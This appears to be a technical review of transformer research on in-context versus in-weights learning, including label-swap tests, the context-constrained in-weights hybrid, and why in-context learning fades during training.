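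Shorter contexts help only a little, because even with eight items the correct label is missing from only one context in 256. An experimenter could exclude it deliberately by choosing only items with the opposite label, but then the network could copy only wrong labels, and such contexts practically never occur in training. The same limits apply to Ku and colleagues' two-label version of Omniglot.

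### How each strategy slows the other

Even if memory and context simply add up, networks often end up with only one of them because both learn from the same error. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is equal in size to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. This is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the context contributes 3 to the logit, it is 0.05, and memorising proceeds at about a tenth of its original speed. At a contribution of 5, the gradient is 75 times smaller than at the start. Likewise, if the network memorises the items first, little error remains from which to learn ICL.

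Whichever strategy develops first holds back the other, even in a network with room for both. Nguyen and Reddy tested this by training the perceptron without attention, and found that the time it needs to memorise *K* items grows roughly as *K*^0.7. In their theory, the time to acquire ICL grows in proportion to the number of context items, *N*. The number of training items at which the network switches from memorising to ICL should then grow as *N*^1.43. In the full transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

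That agreement supports the independence assumption better than the relation between the losses does, because the speed of memorising came from a network with no attention. The theory also explains why outcomes varied so much between runs near the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks there with different random seeds. Most either acquired ICL early or had not acquired it after 450,000 steps, with few cases in between.

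Musat and colleagues proved a similar result for their token task, where memory develops first. Let *f* be the frequency of rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and *v* the share of common tokens whose partner in the sequence differs from their usual one. Once memory is strong, the gradient that trains ICL shrinks to about

*f* + (1 − *f*)*v*

of its original size, at least with a large vocabulary. This is the share of queries that memory can't answer. If 10% of the tokens are rare and the common ones always keep their usual partners, ICL learns at a tenth of the speed. With no rare tokens, it would receive almost no training signal. Rare tokens thus allow a network to go on learning ICL after it has memorised the common ones.

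Repetition in the context has the opposite effect. Musat and colleagues also proved that in long contexts the gradient for ICL is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair appears. If the pair appears three times, as the query's class does in a bursty Omniglot sequence, the gradient should be about three times as large as for a single appearance. But that sequence has only eight pairs, and the proof applies only when other pairs greatly outnumber the repeated one.

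Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, changed the speed of learning directly. They trained networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting transitions in the context or by recognising a chain it has memorised. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network eventually memorised them; with more, it learned to count. Slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled this threshold. This did not change the architecture, so limited storage capacity does not explain the shift. Making memorisation easier, by giving the network the chain's identity, raised the threshold tenfold.

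Gibson and colleagues describe the output as a weighted average of two predicted probabilities, not as a sum of logits. The two descriptions differ most clearly when memory and context agree. For example, if the two strategies give the correct label logits of 3 and 2, their separate probabilities are 0.95 and 0.88. Adding the logits gives 5, or a probability of 0.993, which is higher than either strategy achieves alone, whereas any weighted average of the probabilities lies between 0.88 and 0.95. An experimenter who can disable each strategy in turn could therefore test which description fits using ordinary training sequences.

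### Memory for common classes, context for rare ones

All of Nguyen and Reddy's items were equally common. If some classes are much more common than others, a network can memorise the common ones and still need the context for the rest. For this reason, Chan and colleagues trained networks on skewed class frequencies in 2022. They used 12,800 classes, made 90% of the sequences bursty, and set each class's frequency in proportion to 1/rank^*α*, so a larger *α* means a more skewed distribution.

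With *α* = 0, where all classes are equally common, the networks showed strong ICL on held-out characters and no IWL. As *α* increased, ICL declined and IWL on the ten most common classes generally improved. At *α* = 1, the same network scored high on both, averaged over the last 100,000 of 500,000 training steps. At *α* = 3, IWL on the common classes fell again, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the three most common classes making up 97% of the data. They caution that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

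The class frequencies at *α* = 1 show why a network might need both strategies. The most common class accounts for 10% of all draws, and the top ten account for 29%. The other 12,790 classes share the remaining 71%, so an average class among them comes up about once in 18,000 draws, too rarely for the networks to memorise it.

The ICL score in this experiment comes from new characters and the IWL score from ten very familiar ones. Together they show that one network has both abilities, but not which ability it uses when the context gives a familiar character a different label from the one stored in its weights. Finding that out would require a swapped-label test with separate scores for common and rare classes.

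In a 2024 test of this kind, Bryan Chan and colleagues expected the gate in their model to choose between memory and context according to how often a class had appeared in training. After *n* examples of a class, the memory predictor's avoidable error is at most roughly proportional to log(*n*)/*n*, so it keeps shrinking. The context predictor's error depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant, and more training can't reduce it below a certain level. A gate that selects the predictor with the lower error will therefore switch to memory for common classes first.

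One experiment used ten classes of noisy vectors. Five common classes evenly shared 90% of the draws, and five rare ones evenly shared the other 10%. In the test, each class received the label of the next class in its group, so a network that followed the context gave the new label and one that relied on memory gave the old one. As the training set grew, the networks stopped following the context at a smaller size for common classes than for rare ones. At sizes in between, the same network answered from memory for common classes and from the context for rare ones.

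These contexts contained only one exemplar-label pair. When that pair shows the query's class, a network can pass the test by copying the only label available, without comparing the query to the exemplar. The Omniglot version of the experiment is more convincing because its contexts contain two pairs.

In that version, 20 common characters shared 90% of the draws and 1,603 rare ones shared the rest, so each common character was about 720 times as frequent as each rare one. Over 100,000 training steps, a rare character came up about 200 times. A common one reached that number within the first 200 steps. The networks never followed the context for common characters, but they did follow it for rare ones early in training. They could also follow it for drawings they had not seen in training.

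One result doesn't fit the theory. When Bryan Chan and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, a network trained only on irrelevant contexts never reached a lower error than one trained only on relevant contexts. The theory predicts that the gate should then have continued to favour the context, but the network trained on both kinds of context relied more on memory as the training set grew. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained only on relevant contexts seems to have memorised the common characters too.

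They also found that a language model can follow the prompt for some facts and give the memorised answer for others. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on the home cities of eight people, and it memorised six of them. They then stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city and asked where the person lived. The original model gave the invented city for all eight people. The fine-tuned model gave the invented city for four people, the memorised city for two, and a garbled name that matched neither city for the other two. The four for whom it followed the prompt included both people whose home cities it had not memorised.

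### What an average over classes hides

An idealised network trained on 12,800 classes with *α* = 1 could answer from memory for the ten most common classes and from the context for all others, whose labels it has not memorised. Its scores would then depend heavily on which characters serve as queries.

| Choice of query characters | Swapped-label test | Absent-class test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All classes equally often | 99.9% | 0.08% |
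| At their training frequencies | 71% | 29% |
| Only the ten most common | 0% | 100% |
| Only the others | 100% | 0% |

The first row suggests a network with no memory. The second could come from a network that relies somewhat more on context than on memory for every character. Only the separate scores in the last two rows show the split.

Even separate scores can't show what causes it. The additive model, which has no gate, produces the same swapped-label scores as a gated network if *a* is 3 for every class while *m* is 4 for the common classes and 0 for the others. The context circuit in the additive model still contributes to the answer for common classes but is outweighed by memory, whereas in a gated network it has no influence on those answers.

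A neutral-label test on the common classes would distinguish the additive network, which would score 100%, from a network that ignored the context for those classes, which would score 50%. The label shift that Bryan Chan and colleagues used can't distinguish them, because both networks would answer with the old label.

### Separate pathways for memory and context

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with skewed frequencies on Omniglot. With an exponent of 1, standard transformers again showed some of both abilities, but neither was at its best. Under the same conditions, transformers with 12 layers had stronger ICL and weaker IWL than those with four. Enlarging the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 components almost eliminated ICL and greatly improved IWL, even though another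 layer reduced the output back to 64 components before it reached the transformer.

Chen and colleagues think the conflict arises because a transformer uses one vector to represent both the query's character and the label that the context gives it. They examined the final vector for the query in three networks. With an exponent of 2, the vectors grouped clearly by character, and the label in the context made no visible difference. With an exponent of 0, the vectors shifted with the label but did not group well by character. With an exponent of 1, the result was between these two.

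This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the network computes its answer from the final vector. A network that always gives the stored label will therefore have final vectors that group by character, so the grouping may be a result of the strategy rather than its cause. However, Chen and colleagues report similar patterns in other layers, which the output layer doesn't read directly.

Chen and colleagues then designed CoQE, a network with separate pathways for the query and the context. It stores one vector for each label and compares the query with all of them. For labels that appear in the context, it replaces the stored vectors with new ones computed from the context. With this design alone, the network still came to rely on memory, scoring 55% on the ICL test and nearly 100% on the IWL test. When they added random noise to its outputs during training, it scored 91% on the ICL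 test and 89% on the IWL test.

CoQE's replacement rule should make it behave unusually on tests that Chen and colleagues did not report. If the context swaps labels 23 and 24, CoQE replaces both stored vectors, so it should follow the context. In the label-present test, where label 23 appears beside character B, CoQE replaces the vector that links 23 to X and should fail, although it can pass the absent-class test. A network with the hybrid strategy passes the label-present test and fails the absent-class test.

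Under this rule, if the context gives the trained character X the label 0, the stored vector for 23 remains in place, and the network may well score 23 higher than 0. The ICL test compares only the outputs for 0 and 1, so CoQE's 91% does not measure how often it would answer with the label from the context.

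## The hybrid that takes labels from context and pairings from weights

In 2025, Singh and colleagues found a network that needs both its weights and its context to produce a single answer, a strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network had learned, for example, that the character X goes with the label 23, but it could output 23 only when that label appeared somewhere in the context. Networks that add up information from weights and context, or switch between them, can answer from either one alone.

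### Four tests over one training run

Singh and colleagues used a small transformer so that they could examine its parts. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, uses 64-component internal vectors, and lacks the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) that follow attention in an ordinary transformer. A separate image network, trained beforehand on photographs, converts the drawings into vectors. They trained the transformer on bursty sequences with two exemplar-label pairs and a query, such as X 23, Y 24, query X. The exemplars came from 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each.

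They ran the neutral-label, swapped-label, absent-class and label-present tests throughout training. Chance accuracy is 50% on all of them except the absent-class test, where the model can answer with any of the 12,800 labels.

The neutral-label score starts at chance and rises when induction heads form in the second layer. Soon afterwards the swapped-label score peaks above 50%, so the network then usually follows the labels in context rather than the ones it has memorized. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network has both ICL and CIWL. Over this period the swapped-label score drops below 50% and ends at 0, and the neutral-label score also falls, while the label-present score rises to about 98.7%. With 32 sequences per step, the period runs from about step 94,000 to step 625,000. Each class has been the query about 230 times when it begins and about 1,600 times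 when it ends.

The absent-class score hardly changes, and it was only 0.08% even after a run 16 times as long. If the network had been switching to pure IWL, that score would have risen along with the label-present score. Singh and colleagues therefore define CIWL by above-chance performance on the label-present test and chance performance on the absent-class test.

The training data help explain this outcome. Because a bursty context always contains the correct label, copying one of the two context labels at random cuts the loss from log 12,800 (9.5) to log 2 (0.69). The model then only has to choose between two labels, which takes a much weaker memory than choosing among 12,800.

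### What each strategy scores on the five tests

The table adds the held-out-class test, which Singh and colleagues did not run. It assumes that the context contains two pairs and that each network uses one strategy perfectly. Scoring compares only the two labels in the context, except on the absent-class test, where it compares all labels.

| Test | ICL | IWL | CIWL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out-class | 100% | 50% | 50% |
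| Neutral-label | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped-label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Absent-class | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Label-present | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A network that uses ICL passes the first three tests because the context pairs the query's class with the label scored as correct. In the other two tests, no context example matches the query's class, so the network copies a label from the context roughly at random. That label is always wrong on the absent-class test and right half the time on the label-present test.

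IWL and CIWL both score 50% on the first two tests, because a new character has no stored label and a trained character's stored label is not among the neutral options. Both give the stored label on the swapped-label test, where it counts as wrong, and on the label-present test, where it counts as right. On the absent-class test, IWL can still recall the right label from the weights, while CIWL can only copy wrong labels from the context.

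IWL and CIWL score differently only on the absent-class test, so any combination of tests that separates them must include it. That test isn't enough by itself, because a network that uses ICL scores 0%, as CIWL does, and an untrained network scores nearly the same. The label-present test shows whether the network has stored the pairings. Of the three strategies, only CIWL scores 0% on the absent-class test and 100% on the label-present test.

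A swapped-label score of 0% is also evidence of stored pairings, so the swapped-label test could replace the label-present test at the end of training. It works less well in the middle of the run because, while ICL is still strong, the network can answer with the context's label even if it has already learned many pairings.

### How the second layer finds the label

In the label-present sequence A 23, Y 24, query X, each second-layer head at the end of training directs most of its attention from X to the label 23. It does this whether 23 is the first or second label, and regardless of the character beside it. Singh and colleagues call these heads skip-trigram copiers. A skip-trigram is a pattern of three items with gaps allowed between them. In this example, the items are 23 somewhere earlier in the sequence, then X, then 23 as the output.

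Attention to a label doesn't prove that the head produces the answer, so a further experiment let one second-layer head act at a time and fixed how it divided its attention between the correct and the incorrect label. For every head, accuracy over 5,000 label-present sequences rose almost in step with the share of attention on the correct label. The heads therefore produce the answer by copying whichever label they attend to.

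The heads don't work independently, though. When only one head is active, sharpening its attention makes it more accurate, but when all eight are active, the same change often makes the network less accurate. Singh and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that the heads store the pairings in overlapping form, because eight heads with eight dimensions each are too small to store 12,800 pairings separately.

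### What changes in the first layer

The first-layer heads contribute almost nothing to the output directly. When Singh and colleagues cut the connections from these heads to the output and left the second layer's attention as it was, accuracy on the label-present test went from 98.7% to 98.5%. The second layer relies heavily on them, however. Each second-layer head works with search vectors, keys and values, and all three can draw on the first layer's output. Removing that output from one of them at a time gave these accuracies:

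| First-layer output removed from | Label-present accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Search vectors | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Removing the first layer's output from the keys and values at the label positions lowers the network's accuracy most of the way to chance, but removing it from the search vector at the query's position has little effect.

CIWL doesn't require this arrangement, since a one-layer network in the same paper learned CIWL just as well and never acquired ICL. The two-layer dependence makes more sense as something CIWL shares with ICL, whose induction circuit also needs both layers. As ICL gives way to CIWL, the first-layer heads at the label positions attend to the label itself instead of the previous element.

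Singh and colleagues believe these heads are then translating each label into something like a typical exemplar of its class. In the sequence X 23, Y 24, X, the final X is the query. Under ICL, the position of 23 carries information about the drawing of X just before it. Under CIWL, it would carry information stored in the network's weights about characters labelled 23. In both cases, the second layer can compare the query with the information at each label position and copy the label that matches best. They say this is hard to verify directly. If they are right, it also explains why the label has to be present, since the weights would link labels to characters and the network could look up only the labels in the context.

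Two experiments with saved versions of the network support the idea that the second layer keeps the same function. In one, Singh and colleagues replaced each version's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial flat stretch, the test curves nearly matched the originals. A second layer from a network that used CIWL could thus reproduce the earlier rise and fall of ICL when combined with the earlier first layers.

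The other experiment paired the first layer from one training checkpoint with second layers from later checkpoints. The curves were flat from the first layer's checkpoint onward. With a first layer from the ICL period, the network kept using ICL, no matter how late in training the second layer was taken. The change of strategy therefore takes place in the first layer.

### What the circuit adds to the test scores

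The gap between the absent-class and label-present scores could have come from an ordinary memory that is too weak to pick one label out of 12,800 but strong enough to pick one out of two. The network has a little of this memory. When Singh and colleagues removed all the attention heads, leaving only the direct path from query to output, it still scored 62.46% on the label-present test.

They also did the reverse, removing the direct path while keeping the heads' attention weights and values from the intact network. Accuracy fell only from 98.74% to 96.72%. The weak memory exists but contributes little to accuracy, nearly all of which comes from heads that copy a label from the context. When the label isn't in the context, these heads can't copy it, however well the pairing is stored in the weights.

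Attention in the first-layer heads can also help distinguish the two strategies on ordinary training sequences, where the behavioural tests cannot. On the sequence X 23, Y 24 with query X, both strategies give the same answer and the same second-layer attention, but the first-layer heads attend to the previous element under ICL and to the label itself under CIWL. Singh and colleagues found similar attention patterns in these heads across different kinds of sequence, which suggests that the tests did not make the network behave unusually.

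A familiar sign of ICL can therefore mislead. On training sequences, the finished network's second-layer heads attend to the right label and copy it, so an observer might well identify them as induction heads doing ICL. In a sense they are the same heads that once did ICL, but the network no longer does it. Telling the strategies apart from attention alone requires looking at the first layer as well, or at sequences where the matching label and the memorised label differ.

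### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

Because the strategies share a second layer, they can help each other as well as compete. Singh and colleagues first tested whether CIWL needs ICL to develop before it. They trained a network whose first-layer heads could not attend to the previous element, which blocked ICL. CIWL still developed on much the same schedule as usual, so it does not need ICL to come first.

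CIWL seems to make ICL easier to learn. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with freshly assigned labels, where only ICL works, and it struggled to learn. In a talk on the paper, they say the loss stalled at log 2, the loss of a network that guesses between the two context labels. They then gave a new network half of the CIWL circuit, the second layer and output weights from the end of the standard run, and held those weights fixed. This network learned ICL quickly.

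That second layer had supported ICL earlier in the standard run, which might be why it was so useful. For a stricter check, Singh and colleagues trained a network only on label-present sequences, which CIWL can solve but ICL cannot. Second layers taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into this run still allowed a new network to learn ICL, but earlier and later ones did not. The early ones had presumably not formed the circuit yet, and the later ones had probably become too specialised for CIWL.

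They also switched networks from the same run to bursty sequences. Networks taken from early in the run went through a temporary phase of ICL, while those from late in the run kept CIWL and never acquired ICL. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's finding that whichever strategy develops first holds back the other.

Singh and colleagues also considered whether the network happened to start close to an ICL solution. In the main run, ICL relied on three of the eight first-layer heads, and removing them from checkpoints near the peak of ICL reduced ICL performance to chance. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout. ICL still emerged, slightly later, and faded more slowly.

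They call the combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and describe it with a small mathematical model. It has four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts towards the targets *a*₀, *b*₀, *c*₀ and *d*₀. ICL requires *a*, *b* and *c*, and CIWL requires *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared vectors *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, while *a* and *d* stand for the two possible uses of the first. The errors of the two strategies are

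*E*_ICL = ‖*a*₀⊗*b*₀⊗*c*₀ − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² and *E*_CIWL = ‖*d*₀⊗*b*₀⊗*c*₀ − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖²,

where ⊗ forms all the products of the vectors' components, so an error becomes small only when all three parts fit together. The total loss is

*L* = (*E*_ICL + *μ*) · *E*_CIWL + *α*‖*a*⊗*d*‖².

Because the model multiplies the two errors, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. With a positive *μ*, only CIWL can bring the product to zero, and the *α* term penalises having both *a* and *d*. Both constants are 0.1 in the simulations. CIWL is slower to learn because the vector *d* has 160 components and the others have 20. *E*_ICL drops first, then rises again as *d* approaches its target and the penalty drives *a* to zero.

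The model reproduces the rise and fall of ICL, but Singh and colleagues built in the shared parts, the competition, the difference in speed and the final preference for CIWL. The result therefore shows only that these ingredients are sufficient, not that the transformer works this way. Better evidence comes from an effect they had not deliberately built in, which is that CIWL briefly got slightly worse in the simulation just as ICL was nearly complete. They then found the same brief worsening in the transformer's loss on the label-present test. Setting *μ* to zero made ICL permanent in the model, which led them to a change in the training data that made ICL persist in transformers too.

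### Networks with MLP layers

The two-layer network has few places to store a pure in-weights solution. It has no MLPs, and its image encoder was trained on photographs, so it could not adapt to the labels. Without the attention heads, only the direct path from embedding to output remains. The near absence of pure IWL may be due as much to this design as to the training task.

When Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the two layers, the curves for 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each followed similar trends. With fewer classes and fewer drawings per class, pure IWL was significantly stronger than in the matching network without MLPs. With 12,800 classes but only five drawings of each, ICL faded and then returned. They limited their main analysis to networks without MLPs because the final strategy was harder to establish with MLPs.

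The data mattered even without MLPs. With 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each, ICL still rose and fell somewhat but never dominated CIWL. With only five drawings per class, ICL did not emerge at all, and pure IWL grew a little stronger towards the end of training. The small network also had to learn its own vectors for the positions in the sequence for ICL to emerge, which larger networks don't need to do.

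Evidence from larger networks also suggests that MLPs store much of what a network memorises. In their 2023 experiments with 12-layer transformers, Singh and colleagues applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers, but it faded less when the penalty applied to the MLPs or to the image encoder. They concluded that IWL relies on the MLPs and that weakening it there allows ICL to last. The inference is indirect, and the encoder result suggests that IWL doesn't rely on the MLPs alone. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a larger image encoder greatly strengthened IWL. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) attributes most memorisation to MLPs but reports that combining them with trainable attention contributes further.

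Kapl and colleagues used networks with MLPs and trained the image encoder along with the transformer. These networks acquired some pure IWL from bursty sequences alone. Kapl and colleagues did not run the label-present test, so their results don't show how much CIWL the networks also had, or whether it came before the pure IWL. In the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, label-present scores rose early, which hints at CIWL in larger networks, but they did not examine the heads in that experiment.

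We can therefore reasonably expect larger networks trained on bursty sequences to learn some form of CIWL, since the label is always in the context to copy. It is much less certain that CIWL would be their final strategy, with almost no pure IWL beside it. Exactly how the layers would divide the work is even less certain, because a 12-layer network has many more ways to combine its heads.

A related hybrid did appear in a network with an MLP. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two attention layers followed by an MLP on three tasks that assign labels to the same 64 classes differently. Each context contains four pairs from one task, usually without the query's class. The network has to infer the task from these pairs and recall the query's label for that task.

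Accuracy rose in three stages. At 30 to 40%, the network ignored the context and in effect guessed among the three tasks. At about 75%, it combined its stored pairings with the labels in the context but ignored which item each label belonged to. Minegishi and colleagues call this a semi-context circuit. At 100%, it used the complete pairs.

They explained the middle stage with a simpler version that has two tasks and *K* classes, each class with its own label. Memory narrows the answer to two candidates, one for each task. If one candidate appears in the context, it must belong to another class there, so the other candidate is correct. With four pairs, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. The expected accuracy is

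1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1),

which gives 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks that they restricted to this circuit matched the predictions closely.

The semi-context circuit and CIWL both combine pairings stored in the weights with the labels in the context, and both ignore what each label appears next to. But the semi-context circuit uses a label's presence to rule that label out, while CIWL copies the label. The semi-context circuit is also a stage before the model learns to use the whole context, whereas CIWL remained after ICL had faded.

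Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, using film-review prompts with two labelled examples. Attention from each label to its own review was strongest in the early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in later ones. That order matches the circuit that uses complete pairs, so the comparison is no evidence that a language model uses either hybrid.

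## When a test shows that in-context learning has disappeared

When an ICL score falls during training, the circuit that matches the query to the context may have broken down. The circuit may also still work, while what the network has memorized has a stronger effect on its answers. Or ICL may never have dominated those answers, even when the score peaked. The difference matters because the best-known claim about ICL in long training runs, that it emerges and then gives way to IWL, rests mainly on one falling score.

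### The 2023 result

Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning (ICL) can disappear as training continues. They took the 12-layer transformer from the 2022 experiments and trained it for up to 50 million steps on bursty sequences drawn from 1,600 classes. The 2022 runs had stopped at 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked, so ICL looked permanent. In the longer runs, the neutral-label score rose, peaked and then declined, while the absent-class score rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The pattern was the same for both sets of starting weights.

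"The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers" concluded that in-context learning (ICL) "gives way to IWL" (in-weights learning) and that networks tend towards IWL in the long run. This was surprising because every training sequence contained the query's class, so a network could have kept answering by ICL alone.

They then changed the network and the data, one property at a time:

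| Change | Peak of the ICL score | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as steep |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher | More gradual |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
| 12,800 classes instead of 1,600 | Higher | More gradual |
| Class frequency proportional to 1/rank | Much later | More gradual |

Adding classes helped ICL more than adding drawings per class. A network with 1,600 classes of 160 drawings trained on as many images as one with 12,800 classes of 20, but its ICL peaked lower and faded faster. On eight datasets built from the word embeddings of LLaMA models, ICL faded whenever it emerged, and sooner than on Omniglot.

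Only L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the decline. With a moderate penalty, the ICL score stayed level for the rest of the run, while the absent-class score rose and then fell. With a penalty above 0.0001, ICL still faded and the absent-class score never rose. Singh and colleagues inferred that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit.

### Telling a lost circuit from an overruled one

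Suppose a network has learned ICL and its memory of the training labels later becomes strong. The table shows what three scores would eventually be, depending on what happened to the ICL circuit. It applies when scoring compares only the two labels in the context.

| State of the ICL circuit | Held-out-class | Neutral-label | Swapped-label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken down | 50% | 50% | 0% |
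| Working, but outweighed by memory | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Working, but used only for unfamiliar characters | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The swapped-label score ends at 0% in every case, so it can't show whether the circuit survives. The neutral-label test can, unless the network has stopped using the circuit for characters it was trained on. The held-out-class test uses new characters, so it can still detect the circuit in that case, but its score may also fall because the network processes new characters poorly.

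The experimenter needs the swapped-label score from the whole run to find out whether ICL ever dominated. If the neutral-label score rose well above 50% but the swapped-label score never did, the network could use the context but usually gave the label stored in its weights when the two disagreed. A later decline in the neutral-label score would then mean that the network lost an ability that had never dominated.

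Intervening on the network gives more direct evidence. If the in-context circuit still works but memory outweighs it, disabling the memory should bring ICL back. Musat and colleagues did the reverse in their token task. They removed the in-context circuit and found that the network had memorised nearly all the pairs.

Another option is to combine parts of the network from different points in training. Singh and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that the second-layer half of the ICL circuit had survived but the first-layer half had not. The finished network no longer contained a complete ICL circuit, so its ICL had been lost, not just overridden.

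Retraining is less conclusive, because a network that quickly relearns ICL on sequences that require it may have kept the whole circuit or only some useful parts of it. In the same 2025 study, a new network learned ICL quickly when it received only the second layer of a network that no longer used ICL.

All this assumes that there was a distinct ICL circuit to begin with. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* instead describes the fading of ICL as "an underfitting phenomenon". On this view, the network succeeds on new tasks early in training because its memorising is still incomplete, and it refines a single solution throughout, so no circuit breaks down or takes over. The paper argues that transformers behave this way too. This account is harder to apply to the two-layer Omniglot network, where the first-layer heads changed what they attended to as ICL faded.

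*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds a similar rise and fall on several kinds of task, but only when the number of different training tasks is moderate. With few tasks, transformers memorised immediately, and with many, they often kept generalising throughout training. The paper compares the transformer's behaviour with two explicit solutions, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises. Unlike an ICL score alone, this comparison also shows which solution the network is moving towards.

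### The decline starts earlier on some tests

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues ran the neutral-label, swapped-label, absent-class and label-present tests on the same networks. They froze the image encoder because ICL had faded sooner with fixed embeddings, and they trained for less time than in the main experiments.

With 12,800 classes, the swapped-label score rose above one half and then fell, while the neutral-label score had not declined by the end of the run. Someone who used only the neutral-label test would have concluded that ICL was persisting. The scores are compatible because the network could still match a character to its label in the context, but it had started to output the label stored in its weights when the two labels conflicted.

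Singh and colleagues treat a drop in the swapped-label score as an earlier sign that ICL is fading. The neutral-label score did eventually decline in their longer runs with 12,800 classes, though those networks had a trainable encoder. The swapped-label score could also drop without any loss of ICL, since memory can become stronger than ICL while the ICL circuit stays intact, as in the additive example with *a* = 3 and *m* = 4.

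The neutral-label score can stay flat while the circuit weakens. Suppose the context's advantage for the correct label shrinks from 6 to 3 logits. The correct label still has the higher logit every time, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss computed on the two labels rises about twentyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.049. Plotting the loss as well as the accuracy would reveal the weakening.

With 1,600 classes, the swapped-label score rose and fell without ever passing one half, so by this measure ICL never dominated. The main 2023 result also came from networks with 1,600 classes. Those networks had a trainable encoder, and Singh and colleagues report no swapped-label scores for them, so the balance between ICL and in-weights learning may have been different. But in the two-layer networks of 2025, ICL also emerged and faded at 1,600 classes without ever being the stronger strategy. The main 2023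 result may therefore describe the decline of an ability that was already weaker than in-weights learning whenever the two conflicted.

In the two-layer network with 12,800 classes, the swapped-label score fell below one half while the neutral-label score was still above chance. The end of ICL in a single run can therefore reasonably be placed at different points in training, depending on the test. The swapped-label curve shows when the network stopped relying mainly on the context, which happened before the neutral-label curve showed that it could no longer use the context at all.

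### What takes over from ICL

The 2023 claim is that ICL fades and IWL replaces it. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a much smaller network, again on data that ICL could solve completely, but there ICL was replaced by CIWL rather than pure IWL.

The 12-layer networks of 2023 did acquire some pure IWL, because their absent-class score rose. But the score rose very slowly, while accuracy on training sequences was 100%. As ICL faded, something else must have been producing more and more of the training answers, and the absent-class test detected only part of it. The explanation at the time for the slow rise was that a context without the query's class was unfamiliar to the network. CIWL is another explanation, since it works on every bursty sequence and fails on every absent-class one.

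This also weakens one argument about why ICL fades. Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023 that ICL and IWL compete for room in the network's internal vectors, and found that ICL lasted longer in networks with wider vectors. To check whether width was simply making ICL better, they trained some networks on sequences that only ICL could solve and others on sequences that only IWL could solve. Width consistently helped IWL but not ICL, so they attributed the slower decline to reduced competition. However, the IWL sequences never had the correct label in the context, so the comparison only shows how width affects pure IWL. If ICL was actually competing with CIWL, the effect of width on CIWL remains unmeasured.

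### Random embeddings and switched words

Test results can differ even more when the items are words. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, asked whether a model can still use context when a word's embedding carries no information. They call this ability "structural ICL" and ICL with ordinary, trained embeddings "conditional ICL".

They studied the MultiBERTs, a set of language models that copy the design of Google's BERT and come with checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors. The training examples came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. They then applied the classifier to sentences of the form "The dog is happy".

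In the Switch test, the two words trade places, as in "The happy is dog". The model's vector for "happy" reflects the word's position in the sentence if the classifier labels it a noun, and what the model has learned about the word if the classifier labels it an adjective. This is a conflict test, much like swapping the labels of two characters. Anand and colleagues ran it separately on the 1,500 most frequent and 1,500 least frequent nouns and adjectives.

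The Random Token test replaces both words with random vectors, so the noun can be identified only by its position. A reader can similarly tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug".

Seventh-layer accuracy on random tokens spiked early in training and dropped to chance by the end. Results on the Switch test shifted from position towards word identity over a longer period. Context also became less useful for ordinary sentences. The classifier at first did better with seventh-layer vectors than with the bare embeddings, but this advantage shrank until it was negligible, and it shrank faster for frequent words.

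These results are weak evidence that the model stopped recording position. Anand and colleagues trained a new classifier at every checkpoint, on natural sentences in which word identity and position nearly always agree. As the embeddings come to carry more grammatical information, the classifier can rely on word identity alone. It would then fail on random tokens even if the seventh layer still recorded their position in some other form. The shrinking advantage over the bare embeddings is also weak evidence, because once the embeddings give nearly perfect accuracy, context can barely improve it. Training the classifier on switched or random words would show whether the positional information was still there.

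#### A synthetic version

Their synthetic task avoids the classifier. A small BERT-style network receives a short sentence and a query word, and must output three words. If the query is a noun, the correct output is the adjective followed by the noun twice, so "dog is happy" with the query "dog" gives "happy dog dog". If the query is an adjective, the correct output is that adjective three times. The network can either infer each word's class from its position or memorise it. Ten percent of the 10,000 words can be either class, so memorisation alone reaches at most 95% accuracy. When no words were ambiguous, the network did not develop an in-context solution.

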